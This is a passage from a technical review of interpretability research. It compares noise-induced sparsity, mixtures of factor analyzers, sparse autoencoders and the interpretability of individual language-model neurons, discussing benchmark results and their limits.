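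They also ran the only interpretability tests among these studies, on one pair of SAEs for a Pythia model. One test removes the latents tied to an irrelevant attribute and measures how much less a classifier relies on that attribute. The other removes the latents for one class and checks whether this affects only that class. After correcting for the number of latents in use, the fixed-variance variational SAE did better than the top-k SAE on the first test (0.102 against 0.020) and worse on the second (0.106 against 0.191). Because the variational SAE never samples, the tests would be weak evidence about likelihood objectives even if they agreed.

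### Sparse units from noise alone

Adding noise to the input can make an autoencoder's hidden units sparse without a sparsity penalty or a top-k rule. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons to recover clean images, or image embeddings, from noisy versions. The more noise they added, the fewer neurons were active on each input. The neurons developed negative biases, which kept them off by default. Almost none were permanently inactive when the sparse solution appeared.

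A ReLU neuron that is well below its threshold blocks the noise, while one that is on passes it to the reconstruction. If the noise reaching a neuron has a standard deviation of 1, the mean squared change in the neuron's output is 0.0002 when its clean input is −3, 0.08 at −1, 0.5 at 0, 0.76 at 1 and almost 1 at 3. So each active neuron adds a penalty that levels off once the neuron is clearly on. This penalty is more like a count of active units than an L1 penalty, which keeps growing with the size of the activation.

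Bricken and colleagues divide the effect of noise into three parts: it favors neurons that are off, neurons that are far from their threshold when they are on, and neurons that respond to different features. The third effect occurs because two active neurons that read similar directions receive nearly the same noise, and their errors can add up.

Experiments on images offer some evidence that the resulting units are meaningful. Neurons trained on noisy pixels learned oriented edges and spots with a contrasting surround, much like cells in the early visual system. An L1 penalty also produced oriented edges, but only when the researchers kept the weights at unit length. With a top-k rule, the most active neurons had no visible structure, and some others had memorized particular training images. However, the researchers judged the neurons by eye and did not probe them for concepts.

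They also trained small transformers on Wikipedia text, adding noise before each MLP at the start and removing it for most of the training. In a model trained without noise, 17%, 18% and 30% of neurons were active in the three MLP layers. With an initial noise level of 3, the shares were 6%, 2% and 14%, and the validation loss was slightly lower (3.01 against 3.05). Noise early in training can therefore leave a language model with much sparser neurons without raising its validation loss.

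An earlier paper gives the clearest derivation of how noise can turn into a penalty. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, add noise to the hidden units as well as to the input. Consider the noise on the hidden units alone. If the decoder is linear and each unit $h_i$ receives independent noise with zero mean, the expected error is exactly

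$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(\tilde h_i \mid h)\,\lVert w_i\rVert^2,$$

where $\tilde h_i$ is the noisy unit and $w_i$ its decoder column. The penalty depends on the kind of noise:

- If the variance is constant, the added term penalizes only the weights.
- If it is proportional to the unit's activation, the term is $\sum_i h_i\lVert w_i\rVert^2$, an L1 penalty weighted by the squared length of each column.
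- Dropout, which sets random units to zero, gives a variance proportional to $h_i^2$ and therefore an L2 penalty.

So the same reconstruction loss can contain an L1 penalty or an L2 penalty, depending only on how the researcher injects noise.

Noise on the input is harder to analyze. For small noise, the added term is approximately the noise variance times the squared size of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Poole and colleagues made an error in this analysis, which Bricken and colleagues corrected. Training with this penalty in place of the noise produced neither sparse neurons nor edge detectors, so even the corrected approximation leaves out something important. The sparsity seems to depend on noise large enough to push neurons across their thresholds.

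Label noise can also make a network sparse, so the effect is not specific to denoising. In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021) trained a small classifier on clean inputs but gave it a random label 20% of the time. About 20% of its neurons were active on a typical input, compared with 40% when all the labels were correct. Training with wrong labels doesn't require a network to learn anything about the distribution of its inputs, so finding sparse units in a network is weak evidence that it learned them by modeling its data.

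### Denoising as a hidden sparsity penalty

If denoising penalizes active units, the GLP's noisy input could indirectly create a sparsity prior, so the GLP may not be a clean example of a model without one. This would lend some support to Luo and colleagues' comparison between the GLP's noise and an SAE's sparse code. A defender of sparsity could also argue that the GLP outperformed one form of sparsity by using another.

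However, the indirect penalty can favor different solutions than an SAE's penalty does. In the absorption example, $g$ stands for "starts with S" and $s$ for the word "short". With separate latents, the encoder reads $g$ and $s$ directly. If we add noise of variance 1 in every direction and ignore the little that leaks through units that are off, the reconstruction receives noise of variance 2 on "short", where both latents are on, and 1 on other S-words, where only one is.

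In the absorbed version, the general latent must stay off for "short", so its encoder must read $g - s$, which has twice the noise variance of $g$ alone. The merged latent also has a noise variance of 2, so the reconstruction receives that much noise on every S-word. The absorbed version has a lower L1 penalty, but noise makes the separate version better on most S-words and no worse on "short". In this example, input noise discourages the unnecessary use of units without rewarding absorption.

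It's unclear how much of this applies to a GLP. The autoencoder in the example has to keep noise out of its output, whereas a GLP predicts $\epsilon - z_0$, which includes the noise. Units that carry noise can help with this prediction, so there is less pressure to turn them off. A GLP also has a running vector that bypasses the hidden units, and a deep network can compute whether a unit should be on without reading a noisier direction.

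Sparsity also depends on the type of nonlinearity. The GLP's gates use SiLU, which Bricken and colleagues did not test. The closest function they tried was GELU, another smooth version of ReLU. GELU networks became sparse on image pixels but stayed fully dense, by their threshold, on image embeddings, which are more like the activations a GLP models. Sigmoid and tanh networks generally became only weakly sparse or not sparse at all.

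Even with ReLUs, the objective doesn't always determine whether a network becomes sparse. At least on easier data, sparsity can depend on the optimizer as well as the noise. On the embeddings, plain gradient descent with large batches or a low learning rate found a solution with about half the neurons active and a similar loss. On pixels, which are harder to denoise, every network became sparse.

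Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how sparse meta-neurons are, though this is the obvious next step. Hinjos and Urcelay note that they read their meta-neurons only with single-unit probes. Luo and colleagues also used all-unit probes and looked at the texts that most strongly activate a few meta-neurons, but neither method shows how many meta-neurons are active at once. Other diffusion models provide some indirect evidence. *Activation Concentration* (2026), a study of how hardware could run image, video and audio diffusion models faster, describes GELU units whose outputs are often near zero. But GELU gives an output near zero for any strongly negative input, so this doesn't show that diffusion training causes the near-zero outputs.

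A measurement on a GLP would need a baseline for the same reason. The participation ratio that Kadkhodaie and colleagues used would suit meta-neurons because it needs no threshold. The ratio is about 0.64 for coordinates with Gaussian values, but about 0.28 for meta-neurons whose two projections are independent standard Gaussians. An untrained GLP could therefore look fairly sparse.

It would be useful to compare sparsity in the trained GLP and in the same network with random weights, at several noise levels. If the trained network is much sparser and its sparsest units are also the best single-unit probes, denoising probably has some of the same effect as the sparsity penalty in an SAE. If the meta-neurons stay dense while their scores improve, hidden sparsity probably doesn't explain the GLP's results.

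## Mixtures of factor analyzers compared with sparse autoencoders

A GLP's loss is only loosely a likelihood, but a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) is a density model simple enough to give the exact probability of an activation. Researchers can also read an MFA's parts directly from its parameters. Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs on language model activations and compared them with SAEs.

### The model

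An MFA describes the activations as $K$ overlapping Gaussian clouds, called components. To generate an activation, choose component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, start from its center $\mu_k$ (the *centroid*), and add a random offset:

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi).$$

Each component is therefore an ordinary factor analysis model with its own center. The columns of $W_k$, called *loadings*, span the few directions in which activations vary most around that center. All the components share the diagonal noise covariance $\Psi$. The density of an activation is

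$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\big(x \mid \mu_k,\; W_kW_k^T + \Psi\big),$$

and training minimizes the average of $-\log p(x)$ by gradient descent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ came from component $k$ is

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, W_kW_k^T+\Psi)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, W_jW_j^T+\Psi)}.$$

This is the component's posterior weight. The best estimate of the coordinates inside the component is

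$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^T\Psi^{-1}W_k)^{-1}\,W_k^T\Psi^{-1}(x-\mu_k).$$

When one component has nearly all the weight, the activation splits into a region and an offset, $x \approx \mu_k + W_k\hat z_k$.

For example, take two equally common components in a plane, with noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. Component A has its center at (0, 0) and one loading, (0, 2), which stretches it vertically. Component B has its center at (4, 0) and the loading (2, 0), which stretches it horizontally. An activation at (1.8, 0) is closer to the center of A. But A has a horizontal variance of only 1, while B has 5, so the density under B is higher by a factor of

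$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1.8^2}{2} - \frac{2.2^2}{2\cdot 5}\right) = 3.1 .$$

The posterior weights are 0.24 for A and 0.76 for B. Inside B, the estimated coordinate is −0.88, which gives an offset of (−1.76, 0) and a reconstruction of (2.24, 0).

In a real language model, the posterior weights are rarely this balanced, because the evidence from thousands of coordinates adds up. Suppose two components have the same spherical covariance and their centers differ by only 0.2 standard deviations in each of 4,096 coordinates. For a typical activation from one of them, the log odds in its favor are half the squared distance between the centers, or about 82. The other component's weight is then around $10^{-36}$.

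An MFA can be very sparse without any sparsity penalty. The weights must add up to 1, and one component usually gets almost all the weight. An MFA with 8,000 components and ten loadings each has about 88,000 coefficients, but it describes a typical activation with 11 of them. This sparsity comes from the assumption that each activation has a single source. An MFA resembles a block-sparse featurizer with one active block, except that each block also has its own center.

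That assumption is poor if activations are sums of several concepts. Suppose each activation combines one of 100 topics with one of 10 tones. An additive model needs 110 directions, while a mixture needs either 1,000 components or 100 topic components that each relearn the tones in their own loadings. An MFA failed to recover the shapes when Fel and colleagues tested it on synthetic sums of known manifolds. Relearning the tones also means that the first coordinate in one region is unrelated in meaning to the first coordinate in another, a drawback that *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) points out for region-by-region codes in general. An SAE latent adds the same direction wherever it fires, so it may also keep the same meaning.

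### Broad and narrow regions

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs, with 1K, 8K and 32K components for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each component had ten loadings (rank 10). The training data were 100 million residual-stream activations from the Pile, a large collection of text.

Some components were narrow, covering a single token such as "National" in different contexts, while others were broad, covering a theme such as film and fiction genres. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to label 600 components, and its labels matched those of three people on all 29 sampled components. As the number of components grew, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even at 32K.

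Broad concepts often span several components. Happiness and surprise, for instance, have separate components that lie near each other in a larger area for emotions. For 670 components from the 8K models, a language model judged whether each one's three nearest neighbors shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. Spreading a concept over several components is much like feature splitting in SAEs, and it would lower an MFA's score in a single-unit probe in the same way. Shafran and colleagues don't report such a probe, so there is no MFA score to compare with the GLP's.

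The loadings also look meaningful. When Shafran and colleagues moved activations towards the centroid of the genre component, the language model became more likely to produce words like "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". Adding a single loading made words from a narrower group more likely, such as fantasy and role-playing games, television series, or spies and detectives. Annotators rarely failed to find a pattern in a loading, but they agreed only modestly on whether a pattern was semantic or syntactic.

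It is a little surprising that the loadings are readable, because the likelihood doesn't determine the axes within a component. The likely explanation is that almost any direction through a cluster of film genres separates some genres from others, so a reader who sees the most extreme examples will find a theme. Readable loadings are therefore good evidence that the subspace is meaningful, but weak evidence that the model found the right axes within it.

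### How interpretable the parts are

Shafran and colleagues compared the two methods directly by splitting 50 activations for each into parts. For an MFA, the parts are the centroid and the offset. For an SAE, they are the active latents, each multiplied by its decoder column. They calculated the *interpretability fraction*, which is the combined length of the interpretable parts divided by the combined length of all parts. The MFAs averaged 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29. By count, an average of 75% of the active SAE latents were not directly interpretable from the context.

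The gap is large, but the two methods were tested differently. For each SAE latent, a language model read a description from the website Neuronpedia and judged whether it was relevant to the token and its context. For each MFA offset, people compared the activation with the ten activations in the same component whose coordinates were most similar to its own and the ten whose coordinates were least similar. They accepted the offset if the activation and the similar ones shared a concept that was weak or absent in the dissimilar ones. Annotators could therefore accept an offset for any concept they noticed, while an SAE latent had to match a description written in advance.

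The formula also favors MFAs. A centroid includes whatever all activations in the layer have in common. An SAE can put this shared component in its bias, which the formula doesn't count as a part. If a centroid has length 10 and its offset has length 3, the fraction is 0.77 even if nobody can interpret the offset.

Finally, a latent may seem irrelevant only because its description is wrong. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts taken from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. The latent with the matching description detected its concept with an average AUC of 0.695. Choosing the latent that best separated the training examples instead raised the average to 0.917. So for many concepts the SAE had a good latent, but the description was attached to a different one.

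The 75% figure is therefore a good reason for caution when interpreting an SAE's output using the labels now available, but it doesn't show that three quarters of the active latents mix concepts.

Although MFAs give short descriptions of activations, they don't consistently reconstruct them worse than SAEs do. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs reconstruct better in every setting, but their results are mixed. The SAE had lower error at layer 6 of Gemma (0.59 against 0.80 for the 32K MFA) and layer 22 of Llama (0.038 against 0.045). The 32K MFA was slightly better at layer 18 of Gemma (4.48 against 4.60) and far better at layer 8 of Llama (0.004 against 0.023). At that layer, even replacing each activation with the nearest of 1,000 cluster centers gave an error of 0.007, so something was probably wrong with the SAE or how it was run.

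### Localization

Localization tests measure whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that carries a particular variable, so that swapping that part changes the language model's answer in the intended way. Shafran and colleagues used RAVEL, which swaps attributes of cities, and a multiple-choice test (MCQA), where the variable is the position of the correct answer. For both SAEs and MFAs, a supervised procedure chooses which units to swap. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best layer. DAS is a supervised method that learns its own directions for each variable.

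| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

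The MFA beat the SAE on all eight tasks, by 4 to 15 points. This is better evidence than the interpretability fraction because it depends on the language model's behavior, not on a description of a unit. But Shafran and colleagues trained small MFAs for these tests, with 25 to 250 components, on the benchmark's own training prompts, and reported the best of several settings. The SAEs were large and general-purpose. These are also best-layer scores, and on the country task the SAE beat the MFA by 4 to 12 points in layers 6 to 12 of Gemma.

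When Shafran and colleagues restricted swaps in Gemma to centroids, the RAVEL scores hardly changed, but accuracy on MCQA fell from 80% to 39%. The region is enough to identify a city's continent, but the position of an answer depends on the offset.

### Steering

To steer with an MFA, Shafran and colleagues moved each activation part of the way to a centroid:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k .$$

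For SAEs, they added a multiple of the latent's decoder column, which is the usual method. They sampled 250 centroids or latents per setting, tried a range of strengths, and had a language model rate the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the unit's description. The MFAs' median score was about twice the SAEs' on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at Llama's layer 8. Adding components did not consistently improve the score. The MFAs scored higher because their text expressed the concept more strongly, although it was usually slightly less fluent. Prompting and a supervised steering method scored higher than both.

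The scores depended heavily on the method of intervention. In a smaller test at layer 18 of Gemma, the 32K MFA had a mean score of 0.24 when activations were moved towards the centroid and 0.124 when the centroid was added to them. The SAE scored 0.177 and 0.195 respectively, so it did better than the MFA when both used addition. Addition put the MFA at a disadvantage, because adding a whole centroid also adds a second copy of what all activations share. Subtracting the average activation from the centroid first would make the comparison fairer.

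*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of representing concepts with many instances, such as animals or countries, across four language models. Steering towards points around a typical activation for the concept was more reliable than steering along directions from the origin. Much of the advantage came from the starting point rather than the choice of directions around it. A centroid is such a starting point, unlike an SAE's decoder column, which is only a direction.

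### The rebuttal on SAE steering

AxBench had given SAEs a reputation for poor steering. On its scale from 0 to 2, Wu and colleagues found average scores of 0.165 for SAEs, 0.239 for differences between average activations, 0.615 for LoRA (a lightweight form of fine-tuning) and 0.894 for prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) that this underestimated SAEs. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B without retraining them, but changed how they labeled and selected the latents.

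Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it fires, and checked how well this predicts each tag. They dropped tags with too few posts. They also dropped latents with a low *output score*, which measures a latent's influence on the model's output. The score comes from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), which found that latents that respond clearly to an input often steer badly. For instance, one latent that fires on "primary" made the language model repeat "school". Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag from those that remained.

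With these pairs, SAE steering on several forums roughly matched the LoRA scores of about 0.6 that Wu and colleagues had reported for the same language model, but it stayed below prompting. SAEs had scored 0.14 to 0.19 in that earlier work. A control that steered with random latents and their Neuronpedia labels scored about as low as SAEs had in AxBench, so the improvement seems to come from the labels and the selection. Removing the output score or using less sparse SAEs made only a modest difference.

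The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for each of 500 given concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that the SAE represented best. Their tags are also simpler than Neuronpedia's descriptions, and prompting scored higher with them too. The LoRA figure comes from Wu and colleagues' concepts, so nobody has compared the two methods on the same task. Jørgensen and Hansen also couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope, the source of the SAEs in Shafran and colleagues' Llama comparison.

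Still, the paper changes how to read the MFA result. Shafran and colleagues sampled latents at random and used Neuronpedia's descriptions, a method close to the control that scored poorly. Their comparison shows that a typical centroid steers better than a typical latent with its current label, but not that the best centroids steer better than the best latents. Jørgensen and Hansen did not test MFAs.

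### Likelihood or mixture structure

An MFA differs from an SAE in both objective and structure, and either difference could explain the MFA's results. The most direct evidence is a control in which Shafran and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single factor analysis model, which also maximizes an exact likelihood. With the same rank as one MFA component, this single model matched the MFA on RAVEL but reached only 35% on MCQA for both language models, compared with 80% and 71% for the MFA.

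They take this as support for modeling regions separately. On MCQA, likelihood alone was clearly not enough. However, the single-model control matched the rank of only one MFA component, so it had 25 or 50 directions in total, while the MFA had at least 100 components with 25 or 50 directions each. PCA, which also uses one set of directions for all activations, scored 78% and 74%, and beat the MFA on Llama. The single model may have failed because it had too few directions, and a higher-rank version would test this.

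There is also reason to doubt that the likelihood contributes much once the model is a mixture. Budd and colleagues consider autoencoders that can use a different linear map and offset in each region of activation space. With squared error and a fixed penalty for each dimension used, the best such autoencoder groups the activations into clusters, much as K-means does, and runs PCA inside each cluster. A reconstruction loss with a sparsity penalty therefore produces nearly the same structure as an MFA.

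The two objectives even become the same in a limiting case. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and all components have the same rank, then as $\sigma$ shrinks,

$$-2\sigma^2 \log p(x) \;\to\; \min_k\, \mathrm{dist}\big(x,\; \mu_k + \mathrm{span}(W_k)\big)^2 ,$$

which is the squared error of reconstructing $x$ from the best single region. The noise in a trained MFA is not close to zero, so the likelihood can still affect where the regions lie and how they overlap. But this makes the MFA a poor test of likelihood against reconstruction.

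The training procedure supports the same conclusion. Shafran and colleagues started the centroids at the cluster centers that K-means had found in 4 million activations. When they started from random values, the MFA often ended with a worse likelihood and with centroids at nearly equal distances from one another. Maximizing the likelihood therefore did not reliably find good regions without starting points from K-means, which has no probability model. The MFA did reconstruct activations better than K-means, which had 1.3 to 1.5 times its error, but any method that adds ten directions per cluster should do that.

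The mixture structure probably explains more of the MFA's success than the likelihood does, and much of the benefit for steering may come from having a centroid to move towards. If so, the MFA succeeds because its sparsity prior, which assigns each activation to one region, works better than one that represents each activation with a few directions. Running the same steering and localization tests on the original K-means clusters, with PCA inside each, would show what the likelihood adds. Shafran and colleagues had already computed these clusters but used K-means only as a baseline for reconstruction.

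## Neurons in networks trained only to predict

A language model is also a density model, though of text instead of activations. It gives a probability to each possible next token, and these multiply to give the probability of a whole text:

$$-\log p(x_1,\dots,x_T) = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Training minimizes this sum, so it optimizes the exact likelihood, whereas a VAE optimizes a bound and a GLP optimizes a denoising loss. The loss usually doesn't penalize active units. If the network's own neurons each represent a single concept, then single-concept units require neither a sparsity penalty nor a second model trained on the activations.

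### The sentiment neuron

The best-known example comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever's *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads text in order and updates a fixed set of units as it goes. Its gates act on each unit separately, which gives the units a privileged basis, as in an MLP.

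They then ran labeled reviews through the trained network and fitted a logistic regression to the units' final values, with an L1 penalty on the regression weights. The resulting classifier relied heavily on a single unit. A threshold on that unit classified 92.3% of IMDB film reviews correctly as positive or negative, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They could also make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing the unit's value as it generated text. The L1 penalty helped them find the unit but did not affect how the network learned it.

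The sentiment neuron shows that next-byte prediction can put a fairly abstract concept in one unit. It is little evidence about the other 4,095 units, which could all be mixtures of concepts without changing the result. Sentiment is also an unusually favorable concept, because it is one of the main ways product reviews differ. The network also stored sentiment in other units. Donnelly and Roegiest found in 2019 that removing the sentiment neuron barely affected a classifier trained on the rest.

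### Older evidence of mixed neurons

Researchers who looked at neurons more systematically mostly found mixtures. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a person rated neurons from a one-layer language model on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median SAE latent scored 12. This is some of the best evidence for sparsity, because the rater used the same scale for neurons and latents from the same layer. But the layer had only 512 neurons, far fewer than a layer in a modern language model.

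An OpenAI project from the same year studied all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 described each neuron, and the activations predicted from these descriptions had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the real activations for only about 1.7% of neurons.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE latents in two language models by measuring how much a unit's distribution of values differs between concepts. The SAE latents separated concepts better. Luo and colleagues used single-unit probes and found that neurons did better, so the ranking depends on the test.

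### Cammarata's estimate

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread the older evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had worked on the OpenAI project. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

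A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Qwen's neurons can be positive or negative, like the GLP's meta-neurons. Cammarata counts the two signs separately, so a neuron that responds to baseball when positive and to tax law when negative counts as two clean poles. Counting poles is more generous than counting neurons, but it suits single-unit probing. In a test for baseball, the tax law examples would have the lowest values and should be classified as non-baseball, so they would not reduce the AUC.

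The other choices matter more. A neuron with "one main job" can also have minor, related responses, usually at weaker activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on how far down the range of activations one looks and on what counts as one thing, and treats it as a rough estimate.

The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* (2026). They come from different networks and measure different things. A neuron may have one clear meaning that a short description from 2023 failed to capture, or that doesn't predict exactly how strongly it fires.

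Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is about 4 points. The 1.7% figure came from the same network, so the whole increase must come from better tools and a different definition. Cleaner neurons in the newer model account for at most the remaining 20 points between GPT-2 XL and Qwen.

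### What counts as one concept

The dispute over definitions is clearest in an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long used it as a standard example of a mixed neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, because it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. In a revision on 30 October, he clarified that it still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

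Both descriptions can be right. The neuron's activations on cars would count as false alarms in a single-unit probe for cats but as hits in a probe for V shapes. Its responses to the pool table and the train are decent evidence for the V-shape description, because neither "cat" nor "car" covers those objects.

Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron develops new responses close to its existing ones. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would instead combine things because they rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. The difference matters to someone trying to understand the network, since related meanings are easier to guess from one another. It matters less for monosemanticity as a probe measures it, because a unit that responds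 to both "iy" and "do it yourself" is a poor detector of either, even if one response developed from the other.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The objection seems fair, because someone who looks for a common theme after seeing a neuron's examples has a lot of freedom and will sometimes find a theme that isn't there. The way to check a theme is to write it down and test it on new text.

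### Tests on new text

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a removed neuron with activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The simulation covered only strong activations.

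The 73% is more convincing, since a vague description can be enough to rule out random text. Neither number rules out a description that lists two unrelated meanings. Tigges and colleagues examined this separately. They traced which earlier units drive a neuron and which later units use its output, then clustered these circuits into *modes*. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

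Weak activations tend to be the hardest to describe. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the language model's loss by only 2.9%, so the activations people find easiest to describe also seem to matter most.

This result comes from a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models got larger, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. For the largest Gemma 3 model, that is about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, while an SAE typically uses a few hundred latents or fewer per layer.

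Arora and colleagues found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE latents, but they were tracing circuits for particular tasks. Such circuits include only the units that affect the chosen output, so they can contain few neurons even if predicting text in general requires thousands per layer.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons were unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. Selectivity was nearly as high when K-means clusters took the router's place, so much of it came from dividing up the tokens, as an MFA divides activations into regions. Tigges and colleagues' model was not one of the two, and its router depends less on which token it receives. Routing can't explain the estimate for Qwen3-32B, which has no router.

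All these results depend on the text researchers use. A neuron that seems to respond to a single concept on ordinary web pages may respond to something else in unusual prompts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the choice of data as a general problem for Goodfire's claims.

### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) changed the definition in another way by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, its column in the MLP's last weight matrix, to the residual stream. They interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

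A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, though it seems to mix concepts when judged by its inputs. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

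The 1% is a share of sampled cases, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons are clean. It also isn't directly comparable to the scores of SAE latents or meta-neurons, because single-unit probes test what a unit responds to. The John neuron would do badly in a probe for computer security but might do very well in one for whether the next word is "John".

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
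|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL neurons whose description predicts their activations well | 1.7% |
| Cammarata | GPT-2 XL neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B poles with one main job | about 90% |
| Shone and Dunlap | cases where a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | about 1% or fewer |

The result bears on Bricken and colleagues' argument that next-token prediction favors mixed neurons. The mixed neuron in their example has to make two next tokens more likely at once. If this were common in real models, Shone and Dunlap should have seen many neurons adding two unrelated concepts together. But the example had a single neuron for four features, and combining features is less necessary in a layer with thousands of neurons.

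In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. They chose the neurons without labeled data, using each neuron's description, output vector and the examples that activated it most strongly. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. This is a harder test than single-unit probing, which uses labels to choose the unit. The results show that at least some neurons are clean enough for people to choose by meaning.

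### Changing the architecture

Cammarata's InceptionV1 experiment is his most useful for separating the effect of the objective from that of the architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it with later architectural improvements but the same size and data, and judged 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. Better tools can't explain all of the improvement, because retraining the original architecture still gave messy deep layers. When he varied the network's size across a 300-fold range, smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated concepts.

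An earlier experiment at Anthropic made a similar change in language models, replacing the usual activation function with one that multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight within the layer. For two neurons with inputs of 4 and 1, the outputs are 3.8 and 0.05. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. But this function makes strong neurons suppress weak ones, which is a mild form of sparsity prior, and it may have hidden some concepts in the small values.

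### What this implies for the GLP

A meta-neuron and a Llama neuron have the same formula. If width and elementwise gates already make Llama's neurons fairly clean, the GLP may lead by 0.05 because it is a larger network of the same kind.

We can't settle the question with Llama because it is also trained on a likelihood. InceptionV1 is a better test because it is trained to predict an image's label and doesn't have to model the distribution of images. Its clean neurons suggest that a network can form single-concept units without modeling its inputs. The main weakness is that the evidence is one researcher's judgment of a vision model, with no single-unit score to compare with the GLP's.

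Clean neurons also give the residual stream something like an SAE's dictionary. Apart from the word embeddings, the attention outputs and any biases, the stream is a sum of the neurons' fixed output vectors, weighted by their activations. In Llama1B, the eight MLPs up to the middle of the network have 65,536 neurons, and Luo and colleagues probed only the 8,192 in one MLP.

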